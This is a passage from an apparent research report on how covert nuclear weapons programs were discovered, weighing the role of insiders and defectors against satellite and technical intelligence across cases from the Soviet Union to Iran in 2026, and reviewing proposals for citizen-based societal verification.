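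At least two more officials with detailed knowledge of the program defected that year. A tip from one of them led inspectors to the exact room in a Baghdad office building where Iraq kept its nuclear records. The inspectors could act on such a tip because the ceasefire terms gave them powers the IAEA does not normally have.

The timing of the defections weakens Iraq as an example of insider warning. For about ten years, somewhere between 10,000 and 27,000 people worked on the program. According to the public record, Washington received only one report from them about the calutrons before the war, a vague one that analysts dismissed. The well-informed defectors came forward after Iraq's defeat. American officials were unhappy when the first defection became public, because they feared that Saddam would put his remaining nuclear scientists under close surveillance.

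General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had overseen Iraq's weapons industries and knew far more than any engineer. He defected to Jordan in August 1995, and major revelations followed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. The British government told Parliament that the UN and IAEA reports of October 1995 took account of useful information from him (Hansard, 1995).

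Yet Kamel gave the inspectors less new information about Iraq's nuclear work than his reputation suggests. UNSCOM, the UN commission that oversaw Iraq's disarmament, recorded his interview in *Note for the File* (1995). Kamel confirmed that Iraqi engineers had developed centrifuges at Rashdiyah, which Iraq still refused to admit. But Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA already knew about the site and brought it up himself. Kamel also denied that Iraq had ordered a crash effort in 1990 to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel, although the Iraqi government had admitted this to the IAEA. Some of the revelations of 1995 therefore came from the government he had left, which had good reason to confess before he could expose it.

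### Taiwan

As with the Khan network, the CIA had a source inside Taiwan's nuclear program, and how much he added is still disputed. Taiwan's government began laying the groundwork for a bomb about two years after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and Washington became suspicious within a decade. The CIA concluded in 1974 that Taipei was running its small nuclear program "with a weapon option clearly in mind", according to the Taipei Times (1999). In 1978 an American team monitoring Taiwan's nuclear research institute found signs of secret enrichment work, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. Each time the United States protested, Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, gave a new assurance.

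Chang Hsien-yi, an army colonel who became the institute's deputy director, described his work for the CIA in Cheung's 2025 CNN interview, *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. While he was training in Tennessee around 1970, a caller from a "company" invited him to lunch. He declined, and realized only years later that the man was from the CIA. The CIA approached him again in 1980, and he agreed to talk. He passed a lie-detector test and became a regular informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer he knew as Mark in safehouses around Taipei, where he answered questions, checked intelligence the CIA already had and handed over photographs of documents. He said he feared that a Taiwanese bomb would provoke an attack from China, and that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 strengthened his resolve.

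In January 1988 the CIA took Chang and his family to the United States. He had told the United States about a secret plant under construction that could have produced plutonium, the Los Angeles Times reported that March, citing the New York Times. American specialists then dismantled a plutonium separation plant and oversaw the removal of heavy water and used reactor fuel. David Albright, who wrote a history of the program, told CNN that Chang gave the United States "heavy evidence that Taiwan couldn't deny".

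In the Taiwanese book *台灣核彈* ("Taiwan's nuclear bomb"), 童 (2026) doubts that Chang was a long-serving, high-level spy. American inspectors kept visiting the institute and could see the new shielded laboratory at the center of the dispute. 童 asks why the CIA, if the institute's deputy director was working for it, waited so long to act and then gave him up as a source when nobody in Taiwan had found him out. 童 accepts that the CIA had recruited Chang at some point, and notes that the Americans intervened to get him permission for a trip to the United States three months before he vanished.

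The delay is not strong evidence against Chang's account. Intelligence services often leave a source in place while a program continues, and Chiang's death that January gave Washington a more cooperative president to press. But the 1984 date comes mainly from Chang, who has a reputation to defend. In either version, he did not discover the Taiwanese program, and at most he revealed one plant and supplied proof of its purpose.

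### The Soviet Union

The Soviet program was too big to hide completely. American analysts were already estimating its progress in 1946 but misjudged its pace. They learned of the first Soviet test, conducted in August 1949, from radioactive debris in the air.

Human sources arrived in large numbers only later. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union had put German scientists and technicians to work on its nuclear project, some of them volunteers and many of them deportees. It released most of them in 1954 and 1955, after moving them to ordinary factory jobs for a few years so that their knowledge would go out of date. Under a program called Operation DRAGON, British and American intelligence services worked out which Germans were in the Soviet project and when they would return, and secretly encouraged those who settled in East Germany to defect. Burr (2018), in *CIA Debriefed Soviet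 H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, describes the resulting reports, which covered uranium metal, isotope separation and reactor research in some detail.

The returning Germans knew a great deal about past work and much less about current work. By 1951, the Soviets had increasingly excluded those at the Obninsk reactor institute from its main work. Heinz Barwich, who had won a Stalin Prize for helping to enrich uranium, told American nuclear experts over dinner in 1957 that he had promised the Soviets to keep his knowledge secret. When the Americans later tried to find out what he knew, the conversation grew so tense that somebody had to change the subject. He defected seven years later. Despite all this questioning, American intelligence took decades to recognize that the Soviets were using centrifuges, the delay that Kemp described in his MIT lecture.

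One CIA source did describe a production plant before it started up. In mid-1957 he was at the secret complex in Siberia later known as Krasnoyarsk-26, where the Soviet Union began producing plutonium the following year in a plant that was entirely underground. He reported that security was tight, that workers were sweating in the heat, and that some people there believed it was an atomic installation, even though the guards had strict orders not to speculate. Burr thinks he may have been a German prisoner of war. He was there while the plant was still being finished, so he would still have been there even if robots had later run it.

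### South Africa, Syria and North Korea

In August 1977, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Carter that Soviet satellites had spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. The Americans drafted a reply asking for the coordinates, and within two days their own satellites were photographing the site. This is the clearest recorded case of discovery from space, although Brezhnev would probably have credited his satellites even if an agent had told the Soviets where to look.

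South Africa canceled the test but kept the program. According to the Wilson Center, American analysts found "persuasive but circumstantial evidence" in 1978 that the country was trying to build nuclear weapons, but they could not tell whether it could make highly enriched uranium. It later built six bombs. The government began dismantling the program in late 1989 and joined the NPT in 1991, but did not admit that the bombs had existed until President F. W. de Klerk announced it in March 1993. No foreign government has disclosed that an informant told it about them earlier. The program's staff was tiny compared with Iraq's, yet both countries kept important secrets for about a decade, so staff size alone does not explain how long a secret lasts.

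In the MIT News interview *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*, the political scientist Vipin Narang blamed poor coverage of the Southern Hemisphere and South Africa's skill at obscuring what its plants could do.

Syria's reactor was harder to hide than a bomb workshop. It stood above ground, and North Korea had designed it. Israeli jets destroyed it in 2007, when President Bashar al-Assad was "within weeks of the finish line", as Narang put it in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. American intelligence had missed the early phases of construction, according to Sokolski (2018), in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*. How Israel first learned what the building was remains publicly unsettled, so the case is not evidence for or against the value of insiders. It shows that a state can build a large structure where satellites can see it without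 analysts promptly recognizing it as a reactor.

North Korea exposed its own enrichment plant. On November 12, 2010, officials at the Yongbyon nuclear complex took three American visitors to an observation deck. One visitor, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had expected a few small groups of centrifuges. He saw more than a thousand, and his hosts told him there were 2,000. They said construction had begun in April 2009. Hecker had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it housed different equipment.

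The United States had accused North Korea of enriching uranium as early as October 2002, and researchers had traced suspicious purchases and contacts with Pakistan. But nobody outside seems to have known where the enrichment plant was or how large it was, even though it was at one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. Hecker worried most about another plant elsewhere, at least as large and set up to make weapons material. He thought outsiders would struggle to find it, since they had failed to notice this one.

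### Comparing the cases

The table below compares these six programs with the three famous cases. "Hidden" means hidden from foreign governments, and an asterisk marks an entry that is disputed or unsettled.

| Program | Years hidden | First discovery | Insiders' part | Technical part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Never wholly; 34 years for centrifuges | American estimates by 1946 | Germans and defectors added detail, mostly from 1954 | Debris from the 1949 test |
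| Israel (Dimona) | 1957–1960 | Third-hand tip, 1960* | Tip-off and purpose | Aerial photographs, 1958*; ground photographs, 1960 |
| Taiwan | About 1966 to the early 1970s; plutonium plant to 1988* | American suspicion by 1974 | Chang revealed the plutonium plant* | Monitoring and inspections |
| South Africa | Test site to 1977; bombs to 1993 | Soviet satellites, 1977* | None known | Satellite images of the test site |
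| Iraq (calutrons) | About 1981–1991 | Engineer's defection, 1991 | First full account; location of records | Inspections confirmed it |
| Libya (Khan network) | About 16 years | CIA penetration of the network* | Tinner identified a shipment* | Satellites tracked the cargo |
| Iran (Natanz) | Program 1985 to about 1991; plant to about 2001 | American imagery and purchasing data | Exiles publicized it; their source is unknown* | Satellite images |
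| Syria (reactor) | To 2007 | Israel, by unsettled means* | Unknown* | Early construction missed |
| North Korea (enrichment) | Suspected by 2002; plant 2009–2010 | State showed the plant to visitors | None known | Purchases pointed to the program; plant missed |

Iraq is the only well-documented case in which an insider revealed something important that foreign governments knew nothing about. Dimona comes close, if an employee repeating an oil executive's remark counts as an insider. Libya might also qualify, depending on when the CIA recruited Urs Tinner. Insiders more often helped later, by showing what a known site was for or supplying evidence that a government could not deny.

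Narang's (2016) *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* describes four strategies states use to pursue a bomb: hiding the effort, racing openly, stopping just short of a weapon, and working under the protection of a great power. Switzer's (2024) review, *Seeking The Bomb*, reports that Narang's later book counts 10 states that tried to build the bomb in secret and finds that only South Africa succeeded. This seems at first to make a stronger case for leaks, since a failure rate of nine in ten suggests that secrets of this size nearly always get out.

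But Narang counted how programs ended, and discovery is only part of the explanation. Iraq lost its program because it invaded Kuwait. Kay thought Saddam would already have had a weapon if he had waited until 1994 to invade. The count also leaves out states protected by a great power, including Israel and North Korea, which built bombs even though their programs were discovered. Switzer praises the case studies but treats Narang's model as a rule of thumb, partly because its starting assumption and its first question both concern whether the state faces a threat.

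Henry Sokolski's project for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a research group in Washington, examined what governments did with the warnings they received. Historians wrote up eight cases, and former officials who had worked on them criticized the drafts. Sokolski concluded that governments that failed to act effectively had rarely lacked timely intelligence. American agencies understood Pakistan's progress well, but policymakers had other priorities. The United States moved quickly against South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s because the politics of the moment favored it. If he is right, losing insiders would matter most when a government was ready to act and lacked only proof. However, the project drew on programs with a rich intelligence record, so it was unlikely to find many cases where intelligence was missing.

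In the Soviet, Indian and Iraqi cases, analysts often went wrong because they lacked information specific enough to overturn what they already believed. A well-placed insider is one of the few sources of such information. The Iraqi engineer provided it about calutrons, which analysts had ruled out for reasons that photographs of buildings were unlikely to change.

Knowing more about a government's intentions does not necessarily make assessments of its nuclear program more accurate, however. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* found this when it compared American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s through the 1980s. In 1969 British analysts promised their government six months' warning of an Indian atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one, but said India might conceal a simple demonstration. They gave no such warning before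 India tested a device in 1974. The study covers only two countries and is mostly about judging intentions, which is a different problem from finding a hidden plant.

### What is missing from the record

The table leaves out any programs that were never exposed. On a generous reading, insiders gave the first warning in three of its nine cases (Dimona, Iraq and Libya). If three more programs had stayed secret, the true figure would be three in twelve, and a new program would be less likely to set off such a warning than the known cases suggest. Nobody knows how many cases are missing, but South Africa suggests there could be some, since historians know about its six bombs largely because its government chose to reveal them.

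Secrecy about sources distorts the record in the other direction, because a government that wants to protect a living agent has good reason to credit a satellite in public. When the CIA released its 1957 reports on the Soviet program sixty years later, it still blacked out everything about who the informants were. American Army intelligence, by contrast, released a detailed description of a Hungarian officer who had watched secret films of Soviet nuclear tests, and Burr could not explain why the two agencies followed different rules. Some discoveries that look technical in the table, possibly including South Africa and Natanz, may have begun with a human source.

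Intelligence services can also invent a human source, either to hide a technical one or to plant a false story. In April 1995 inspectors received a faxed page that appeared to be a letter to Hussein Kamel from a member of a secret Iraqi committee. Zifferero showed it to Kamel that August, and they agreed it was fake. Kamel guessed that a foreign intelligence service, possibly Egypt's, had written it, but offered no proof.

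These distortions may not cancel out. Insiders look less useful than they were because some sources remain secret, and every kind of detection looks better than it was because programs that were never exposed aren't counted.

### Insiders who misled

The faxed letter was connected in some way with Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who had left the country. Kamel told the inspectors that Hamza was "a professional liar" who had been useless at his job. Four years later, Albright and O'Neill (1999) described him in *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* as a senior scientist who had held several high-level positions. The US Department of Energy had commissioned that project on the understanding that Hamza alone would write the report. Kamel was hardly a fair judge of a man who had defected before him, but two insiders from the same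 program could still leave outsiders with opposite ideas of how much Hamza knew.

Kamel's testimony misled people because officials quoted only part of it. President Bush cited him in October 2002 while arguing for war with Iraq, and Secretary of State Colin Powell did the same at the United Nations the following February. A Newsweek reporter then obtained the transcript of the 1995 interview. In it, Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons after the Gulf War but kept the engineering details, according to Democracy Now!. He also told the inspectors that nuclear work had stopped, although the blueprints still existed on microfiche. Kamel was right on the most important question, since American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that it had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons capability after 1991.

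Misread technical evidence did at least as much damage in that episode. Iraq had tried to buy specialized aluminum tubes, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought they could be for centrifuges. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew far more about enrichment, correctly said the tubes suited conventional rockets. The analysts disagreed about the tubes' purpose even though they had tubes to study.

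Claims from exile groups need particular caution because these groups usually want to bring down the government they are reporting on. The NCRI identified a real site at Natanz but was wrong about its purpose. Inspectors can check such claims against satellite images, but they also check them with other insiders, as Zifferero did when he showed Kamel the fax. If automation left only a handful of people who knew about a program, it would be harder to disprove false reports as well as to obtain true ones.

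The premise that insiders supplied much of the warning about past covert programs is therefore only partly right. The cases support it fairly well when insiders revealed what a site was for or supplied proof that a government could not deny. There is less support for the idea that insiders were the first to reveal programs, with only one strong case in the table and a few arguable ones. These insiders also held very different jobs. Vanunu and perhaps the Iraqi engineer did the kind of technical work that machines might take over. Kamel ran an industry, Chang was a deputy director and Tinner was a supplier, and a state with an automated plant would still need people like them.

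## What recruited insiders added in Iran after 2002

The exiles' press conference in August 2002 made Natanz public, and inspectors soon began visiting it. American and Israeli intelligence services still spent much of the next two decades recruiting Iranians who worked in or near the nuclear program. Most of what these recruits supplied concerned sites that governments already knew about, so the case shows what a government without insiders could lose besides news of secret sites.

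The evidence is uneven. A former CIA officer and an Iranian engineer have each publicly described their own part, and a few former officials have spoken under their own names. Most of the rest comes from anonymous U.S. and Israeli officials, whose agencies benefit if Iran believes they know everything.

### How the CIA approached Iranian scientists

The fullest account is David D. Kirkpatrick's New Yorker article *He Helped Stop Iran from Getting the Bomb*, which the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 4/7/26* (2026) excerpted. The article's main source is Kevin Chalker, who set out to join the CIA after the September 11 attacks. The agency assigned him to work against Iran's nuclear program. Kirkpatrick also drew on internal CIA documents and former senior officials, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya.

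As Chalker understood it, the Pentagon had suggested sending commandos to kill key Iranian scientists, and the CIA proposed trying to recruit them as defectors first. Slashdot's *America's CIA Recruited Iran's Nuclear Scientists*, which quotes the article at length, includes his paraphrase of the CIA's pitch: "if they say no, then you can kill them." President George W. Bush authorized the CIA's operation. A more senior CIA official confirmed this account in broad outline.

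Chalker typically had about ten minutes with each scientist. He offered the man and his family a comfortable new life in the United States, and told him he would be assassinated if he refused. Kirkpatrick found no evidence that the United States killed any of the scientists. A former senior CIA official told Kirkpatrick it mattered only that the scientists believed the threat. They had good reason to believe it, because Israel was killing Iranian scientists. Other former officials said the CIA had sometimes shared intelligence that helped Israel find a scientist.

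According to the article, three-quarters of the many scientists Chalker approached agreed to cooperate, and he is confident that the others were killed. If both claims are true, the operation may have been fairly small. ProPublica reports that Israel killed at least four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. If those four were the quarter who refused, Chalker approached about 16 people and recruited about 12. If he recruited many more, other scientists must also have been killed, either after 2012 or without being reported.

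The Los Angeles Times (2007) revealed the program, known inside the CIA as Brain Drain, long before Chalker spoke. The New Republic's *What Did The Iranian Defectors Say?* quotes the newspaper's finding that the effort began in 2005 and had led to a "handful" of significant departures. The CIA mainly wanted to weaken the Iranian program by taking away people it needed, though it also wanted to gather intelligence.

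Chalker has a reputation to defend. He says his work prevented Iran from getting a bomb, and that information he helped obtain laid the groundwork for the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2015 nuclear deal and the American air strikes of 2025. Former spies almost never talk about their operations, and he may resent the CIA for not helping him in a later lawsuit. He is a better witness to the recruitment approaches he made than to their results, because other people decided how to use the information.

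The CIA had trouble reaching scientists inside Iran, so it staged academic conferences abroad. The journalist Daniel Golden describes the method in his book *Spy Schools*, relying heavily on an unnamed former intelligence officer. The agency chose a target in consultation with Israel. It passed between $500,000 and $2 million through a businessman to a scientific institute, which did not know where the money came from. The conference dealt with a branch of nuclear physics that had civilian uses, so Iran had a respectable reason to send the scientist, who usually traveled with guards.

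On one occasion, kitchen staff working for the CIA made the guards ill so that an officer could get a scientist alone. On another, an officer knocked on a scientist's hotel door while the guards slept. That meeting had taken months to prepare and almost fell through because the scientist's superiors would not pay an extra $75 for the conference hotel.

Golden's source said that enough scientists defected to hinder Iran's program. Golden found independent support for one case, that of an engineer who had assembled centrifuges and agreed to defect if he could study for a doctorate at MIT. A professor there remembered a young man in his lab who had worked on centrifuges in Iran, and an academic at another university knew of a defector who had earned an MIT doctorate. MIT administrators said they knew nothing about the case.

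The circumstances of even a public defection can remain in dispute. Shahram Amiri, a researcher at an Iranian university, disappeared in Saudi Arabia, and Iran accused the Saudis and Americans of abducting him. The Daily Beast cited an ABC News report that American intelligence had picked him up there with an offer of resettlement, as part of Brain Drain. Amiri later said the CIA had kidnapped and tortured him. Sadjadpour (2010) pointed out that Amiri had posted YouTube videos while supposedly in CIA detention. Anyone who had talked to the CIA and hoped to return to Iran would have had a strong reason to claim he had been kidnapped.

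### What the recruits supplied

A defector's knowledge starts to go out of date on the day he leaves, as the German scientists returning from the Soviet Union had shown. The CIA faced this problem with a recruit code-named Ejection, who had access to Natanz. According to Hvylya's summary of Kirkpatrick's article, Ejection at first thought Chalker worked for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. He changed his mind when another defector's relative, whom he met by chance in Iran, told him that the earlier recruits were alive and protected in America. Once he agreed to cooperate, CIA headquarters changed the plan and asked Chalker to send him back into Iran. The agency evidently valued continuing access to the plant more than a single debriefing, even though the recruit would bear the risk.

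The best evidence for the value of the intelligence comes from Gary Samore, a former senior Obama administration official who worked on the 2015 deal. He told the New Yorker that the CIA had built a thorough picture of Iran's program, which made American negotiators confident that the agreement would cover all of its enrichment. Some of the intelligence was as detailed as facility blueprints, but Samore could not attribute any specific item to an individual defector.

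Samore's caveat matters because a blueprint can also come from a contractor's files or an intercepted message. He therefore supports the claim that American intelligence knew Iran's plants in great detail, but not Chalker's claim to much of the credit. He also points out that negotiators needed to know that Iran had no other enrichment plant. Photographs of known sites could not show this, but a well-placed person might have heard of another plant if one existed.

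According to the same article, the Pentagon used the defectors' knowledge to build life-size underground replicas of Iranian facilities, matching even the thickness of the walls. The US Air Force relied on these replicas to plan raids on Natanz, the nuclear complex at Isfahan, and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

The only recruit to describe his own work in detail is Gholamreza Hosseini, an industrial engineer whose company helped businesses manage their electricity use. In a Reuters interview (Schectman and Sharafedin, 2022), he said he became angry with the government after firms favored by the security forces took over his contracts. In 2007 he wrote to the CIA through its public website, saying he had worked at Natanz. At a hotel in Dubai, he showed two CIA officers a map of the plant's electricity supply. The map was several years old, but it recorded how much power flowed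 into the site, and Hosseini believed the Americans could use that to estimate how many centrifuges were running.

Reuters confirmed Hosseini's professional background from company records and associates, and he produced passport stamps for most of his trips to meet the CIA. It could not confirm that he had worked at Natanz, and his firm's archived website mentioned only civilian power projects. The CIA declined to comment. If his account is true, a subcontractor who never handled uranium could help outsiders judge the scale of enrichment. An automated plant would also need electricity, and might still need a subcontractor like him to arrange it.

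### The networks that Iran broke up

Iranian agents arrested Hosseini at Tehran's airport in late 2010, while he was on his way to meet his CIA handlers, and he spent nearly a decade in prison. He thought at first that the CIA had betrayed him, because his interrogators seemed to know everything already. Reuters concluded that a faulty CIA messaging system had probably exposed him. The system was hidden in a soccer news website, one of hundreds of similar sites that the CIA had mass-produced for its informants.

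Two independent specialists who examined the archived sites for Reuters found more than 350, at least two dozen of them apparently meant for informants in Iran. The sites were so similar that Iran could have used one to find others. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications system* confirmed that the network was fatally insecure. Former officials told Reuters that the CIA did not fully understand the problem until 2013, after many of its agents had begun to go missing. They also said the agency had kept its most valuable sources off the system.

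The number of people Iran caught is uncertain. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had caught dozens of CIA informants, a claim that served the government's interests. Yahoo News reported in 2018 that the flawed system had led to the arrest and execution of dozens of informants in Iran and China. In internal cables from 2021, CIA leaders warned that the agency had lost most of its network in Iran, according to a New York Times report that Reuters cites. If that report is accurate, the cables are stronger evidence than either government's public statements, because the CIA had no reason to exaggerate its failures to its own staff.

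Iran's nuclear program had not shrunk when these sources disappeared. The CIA lost them because it protected them badly and Iranian counterintelligence took advantage.

### Israel's agents before the strikes of June 2025

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites for twelve days in June 2025, and the United States joined in near the end. Israeli officials have since said a great deal about the spying that preceded the attack. Ten current and former intelligence officials told ProPublica, on condition of anonymity, that about 15 years earlier Mossad had started to rely on Iranians and citizens of third countries for missions that Israelis used to carry out. Some recruits wanted revenge on the government, while others wanted money, medical treatment for a relative or a place at a foreign university.

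ProPublica also reports that Mossad discovered the Natanz plant in 2000 and tipped off the dissident group that announced it two years later. This is stronger support than general belief for the theory that Israel was behind the announcement, but ProPublica does not say which officials told it this or how Mossad found the plant.

Mossad veterans described operatives who walked around Natanz in shoes with double soles that collected dust and soil. Laboratory tests of the samples eventually showed that Iran was enriching uranium well beyond the 5 percent needed for power reactors. ProPublica's sources thought the operatives were probably Israelis posing as Europeans who had come to install or service equipment. They were not insiders, but their cover depended on the plant admitting outside technicians.

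The Times of London saw leaked Israeli intelligence documents on the preparations for the 2025 strikes. Weiniger's *Israeli Spies Have Been in Iran for Years* quotes an intelligence source as saying that every location had "boots on the ground beforehand". The documents describe how spies mapped buildings at Natanz above and below ground, including those for feeding and solidifying uranium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel's urgency to attack Iran came after years of covert intelligence operations*. Israel then hit the plant's power supply and ventilation. The leak came just after a war that Israel wanted to justify, so the documents may exaggerate what the spies achieved. But satellites could not have mapped the inside of an underground hall, and the choice of targets fits the claim that Israel had detailed plans.

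Israel also collected information about the scientists. *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts listed the 100 most important nuclear scientists in Iran and narrowed the list to about a dozen targets. Israel said it killed 11 of them. ProPublica's sources said the dossiers on the scientists showed where their bedrooms were. In addition to human sources, analysts had AI to help them sift large amounts of data quickly, according to an Israeli officer who helped select targets (Euronews, 2025).

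### What outsiders can see in late 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again from February 28, 2026, and hit some nuclear sites. In November, Murphy reported that the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged nuclear power station. That month, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

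In its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. ThePrint reported that the estimated amount is enough for 10 nuclear weapons by an IAEA yardstick, if Iran enriches it further. The IAEA says it cannot provide any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts.

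Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told PBS's *Frontline* after the 2025 strikes that Iran's uranium was "by and large" where it had been, at Isfahan, Fordow and Natanz. In April 2026 he told the Associated Press that it was probably still at Isfahan, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 4/30/26* (2026). These are informed judgments that no inspector has been able to check. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this lack of verification is not evidence that Iran has diverted the material to weapons.

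Inspectors do not even know the exact location of one plant that Iran has declared. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in a tunnel complex there, but nobody has confirmed this. The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because in February 2021 it lost access to the workshops that make them.

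Satellite images still provide some information. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran did not agree. Inspectors also saw work at the bombed enrichment sites but did not know its purpose, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). In October, Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities.

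That is reassuring about the damaged buildings, but less so about Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex near Natanz where Iran has stepped up construction. The Institute for Science and International Security considers it a possible site for a rebuilt centrifuge program. Israel believes that Iran has already moved some of its enriched uranium and advanced centrifuges there, according to Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran's nuclear program*. The public does not know whether this belief is based on a human source, an intercepted message or an inference from photographs.

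Nobody outside the intelligence services can measure how much of the current intelligence on Iran comes from human sources. The open questions, however, are what is in the tunnels, whether centrifuges are running underground and what the leadership has decided, and satellite images are poor evidence on all three. Outsiders watching Isfahan can count the trucks but can't see what they carry, much as they would outside an automated plant. Unlike at an automated plant, though, many people in Iran still know the answers, which is why the American reward could work.

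The United States and Israel have also been reducing the number of people who could inform them about any Iranian weapons work. The 11 scientists killed in 2025 knew more about it than almost anyone else. Their surviving colleagues probably live under closer guard, which would make them harder to recruit. During the 2026 war, CNN reported that the two governments were determined to destroy what remained of Iran's nuclear expertise.

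### What an insider was useful for

Foreign governments used people in and around Iran's program for five purposes. Locating nuclear sites is the one with the weakest evidence. ProPublica reports that Mossad and the American and British intelligence services found out about Fordow, the mountain site that President Obama revealed in 2009, by tracking movements in and out of it. An informant may have told them where to look, but none is publicly known.

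Insiders contributed much more to knowledge of layout, as the replicas and Samore's remark about blueprints suggest. But knowing the layout did not produce agreement about Iran's progress. The leaked Israeli documents described Iran as "within weeks" of a nuclear capability in June 2025. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reports that American agencies estimated before that war that Iran needed nine months to build a weapon, raised the estimate to a year afterward, and had not changed it again by May 2026. The Israeli and American estimates may measure different things, since enriching the uranium takes less time than building a bomb. Even so, years of spying had not settled how close Iran was to a weapon, which mattered greatly in deciding whether to attack.

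Insiders could also supply evidence of intent, including evidence that made Iran look less threatening. The intelligence campaign that included Brain Drain provided much of the basis for the 2007 American finding that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, although officials would not say how much came from defectors. From 2023, the CIA gathered intelligence that Iranian researchers were studying a crude device they could build in about six months. Mekhennet and colleagues report that neither the CIA nor Mossad believed Iran had started building a bomb. Israeli analysts still doubted they would detect it in time if Iran did. Analysts were trying to predict the decision of Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, who died in the first strikes of the 2026 war, so knowledge of his thinking is now of little use.

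The last purpose of recruiting insiders was to gain access for sabotage. Hosseini said the CIA asked him to find weak points in Iran's electricity grid, and he took on new work to get the maps he needed. Reuters could not determine whether anyone used his information. In June 2025, Mossad used more than 100 Iranian agents to attack air defenses and other military targets from inside the country, according to a senior Israeli official. The one recruit whose background ProPublica describes was a student whom Iranian militiamen had tortured. He had no reported connection to the nuclear program, so Israel could have recruited him just as easily if Natanz had employed nobody.

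## Models of how secrets leak as the number of people falls

The programs described so far employed hundreds or thousands of people, so their histories cannot show directly how much warning would remain if a plant needed almost no staff. Arms-control writers considering a related problem during the Cold War argued that a government could hardly break a disarmament treaty in secret, because too many of its own citizens would have to know. A much later mathematical model of conspiracies expressed the same idea as a formula, which can be used to calculate the chance of exposure for 10,000 people or for 50.

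### Inspection by the people

In the late 1950s Seymour Melman, an engineering professor at Columbia University, and Lewis Bohn, who had written on the subject for the RAND Corporation, separately proposed that citizens should report violations of arms agreements to an international authority. Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958) called this "inspection by the people". According to a history of the idea by Bansak (2012), Melman reasoned that a major violation would need many people, any one of whom could ruin it by leaking. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) described a similar approach as looking for violations "in people, not in places".

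The physicist Leo Szilard wanted offices where an informant could walk in with his family, make a statement and receive asylum. In 1961 he also suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars. The accused government would pay it and get the money back if the information proved false. Bohn wanted treaties to make governments outlaw secrecy about violations. When a scientist asked about the idea in 1960, even the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said he would sign such a proposal at any time. Interest faded later in the decade. Bansak links the decline to the worsening Cold War and to the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, which shifted the focus of inspection.

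After the Cold War, Rotblat (1993) revived the idea in *Societal Verification* as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons. He argued that verification methods 90 to 95 percent effective were good enough for other weapons, but that a few hidden nuclear bombs could let a state blackmail others. He did not expect technical inspection to come close enough to 100 percent. He thought citizens could fill the gap because hiding or building a nuclear arsenal takes many people with specialized skills.

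Rotblat also wanted scientists to keep a register of their colleagues and watch for telltale changes, such as a researcher who stopped publishing or an institute that recruited more young scientists than its declared work needed. Gomberg had noticed that kind of surplus training in Israel in 1960. An automated plant would leave fewer such signs because it would hire fewer people. Rotblat accepted the general view that citizens' reports would probably be ineffective in undemocratic countries, but he thought a treaty with local monitoring offices would help, since a few genuine reports could start an investigation.

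More recent versions of societal verification depend less on insiders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* focuses on social media, large data sets and commercial satellite images. Corey Hinderstein, the analyst who publicly identified Natanz as a centrifuge plant, chaired the group that wrote it. Another member, Bryan Lee, was skeptical about the public's role. In WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media*, he pointed out that informants who post online can still be arrested and that false information also spreads there. He expected experts to gain more from these tools than amateurs would. Automation would not hinder people who study satellite images, but they can see only the outside of a plant.

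### Portnoy's four conditions

Portnoy's *Arms Control Procedure* (1971) contains the most careful analysis of what citizen reporting requires, though few people were still interested in the subject by then. It sets out four conditions. Enough people must be willing to report, and they must have a safe way to do it. They must also come across the violation and recognize it as one. The authority that receives their reports must be able to tell which are true.

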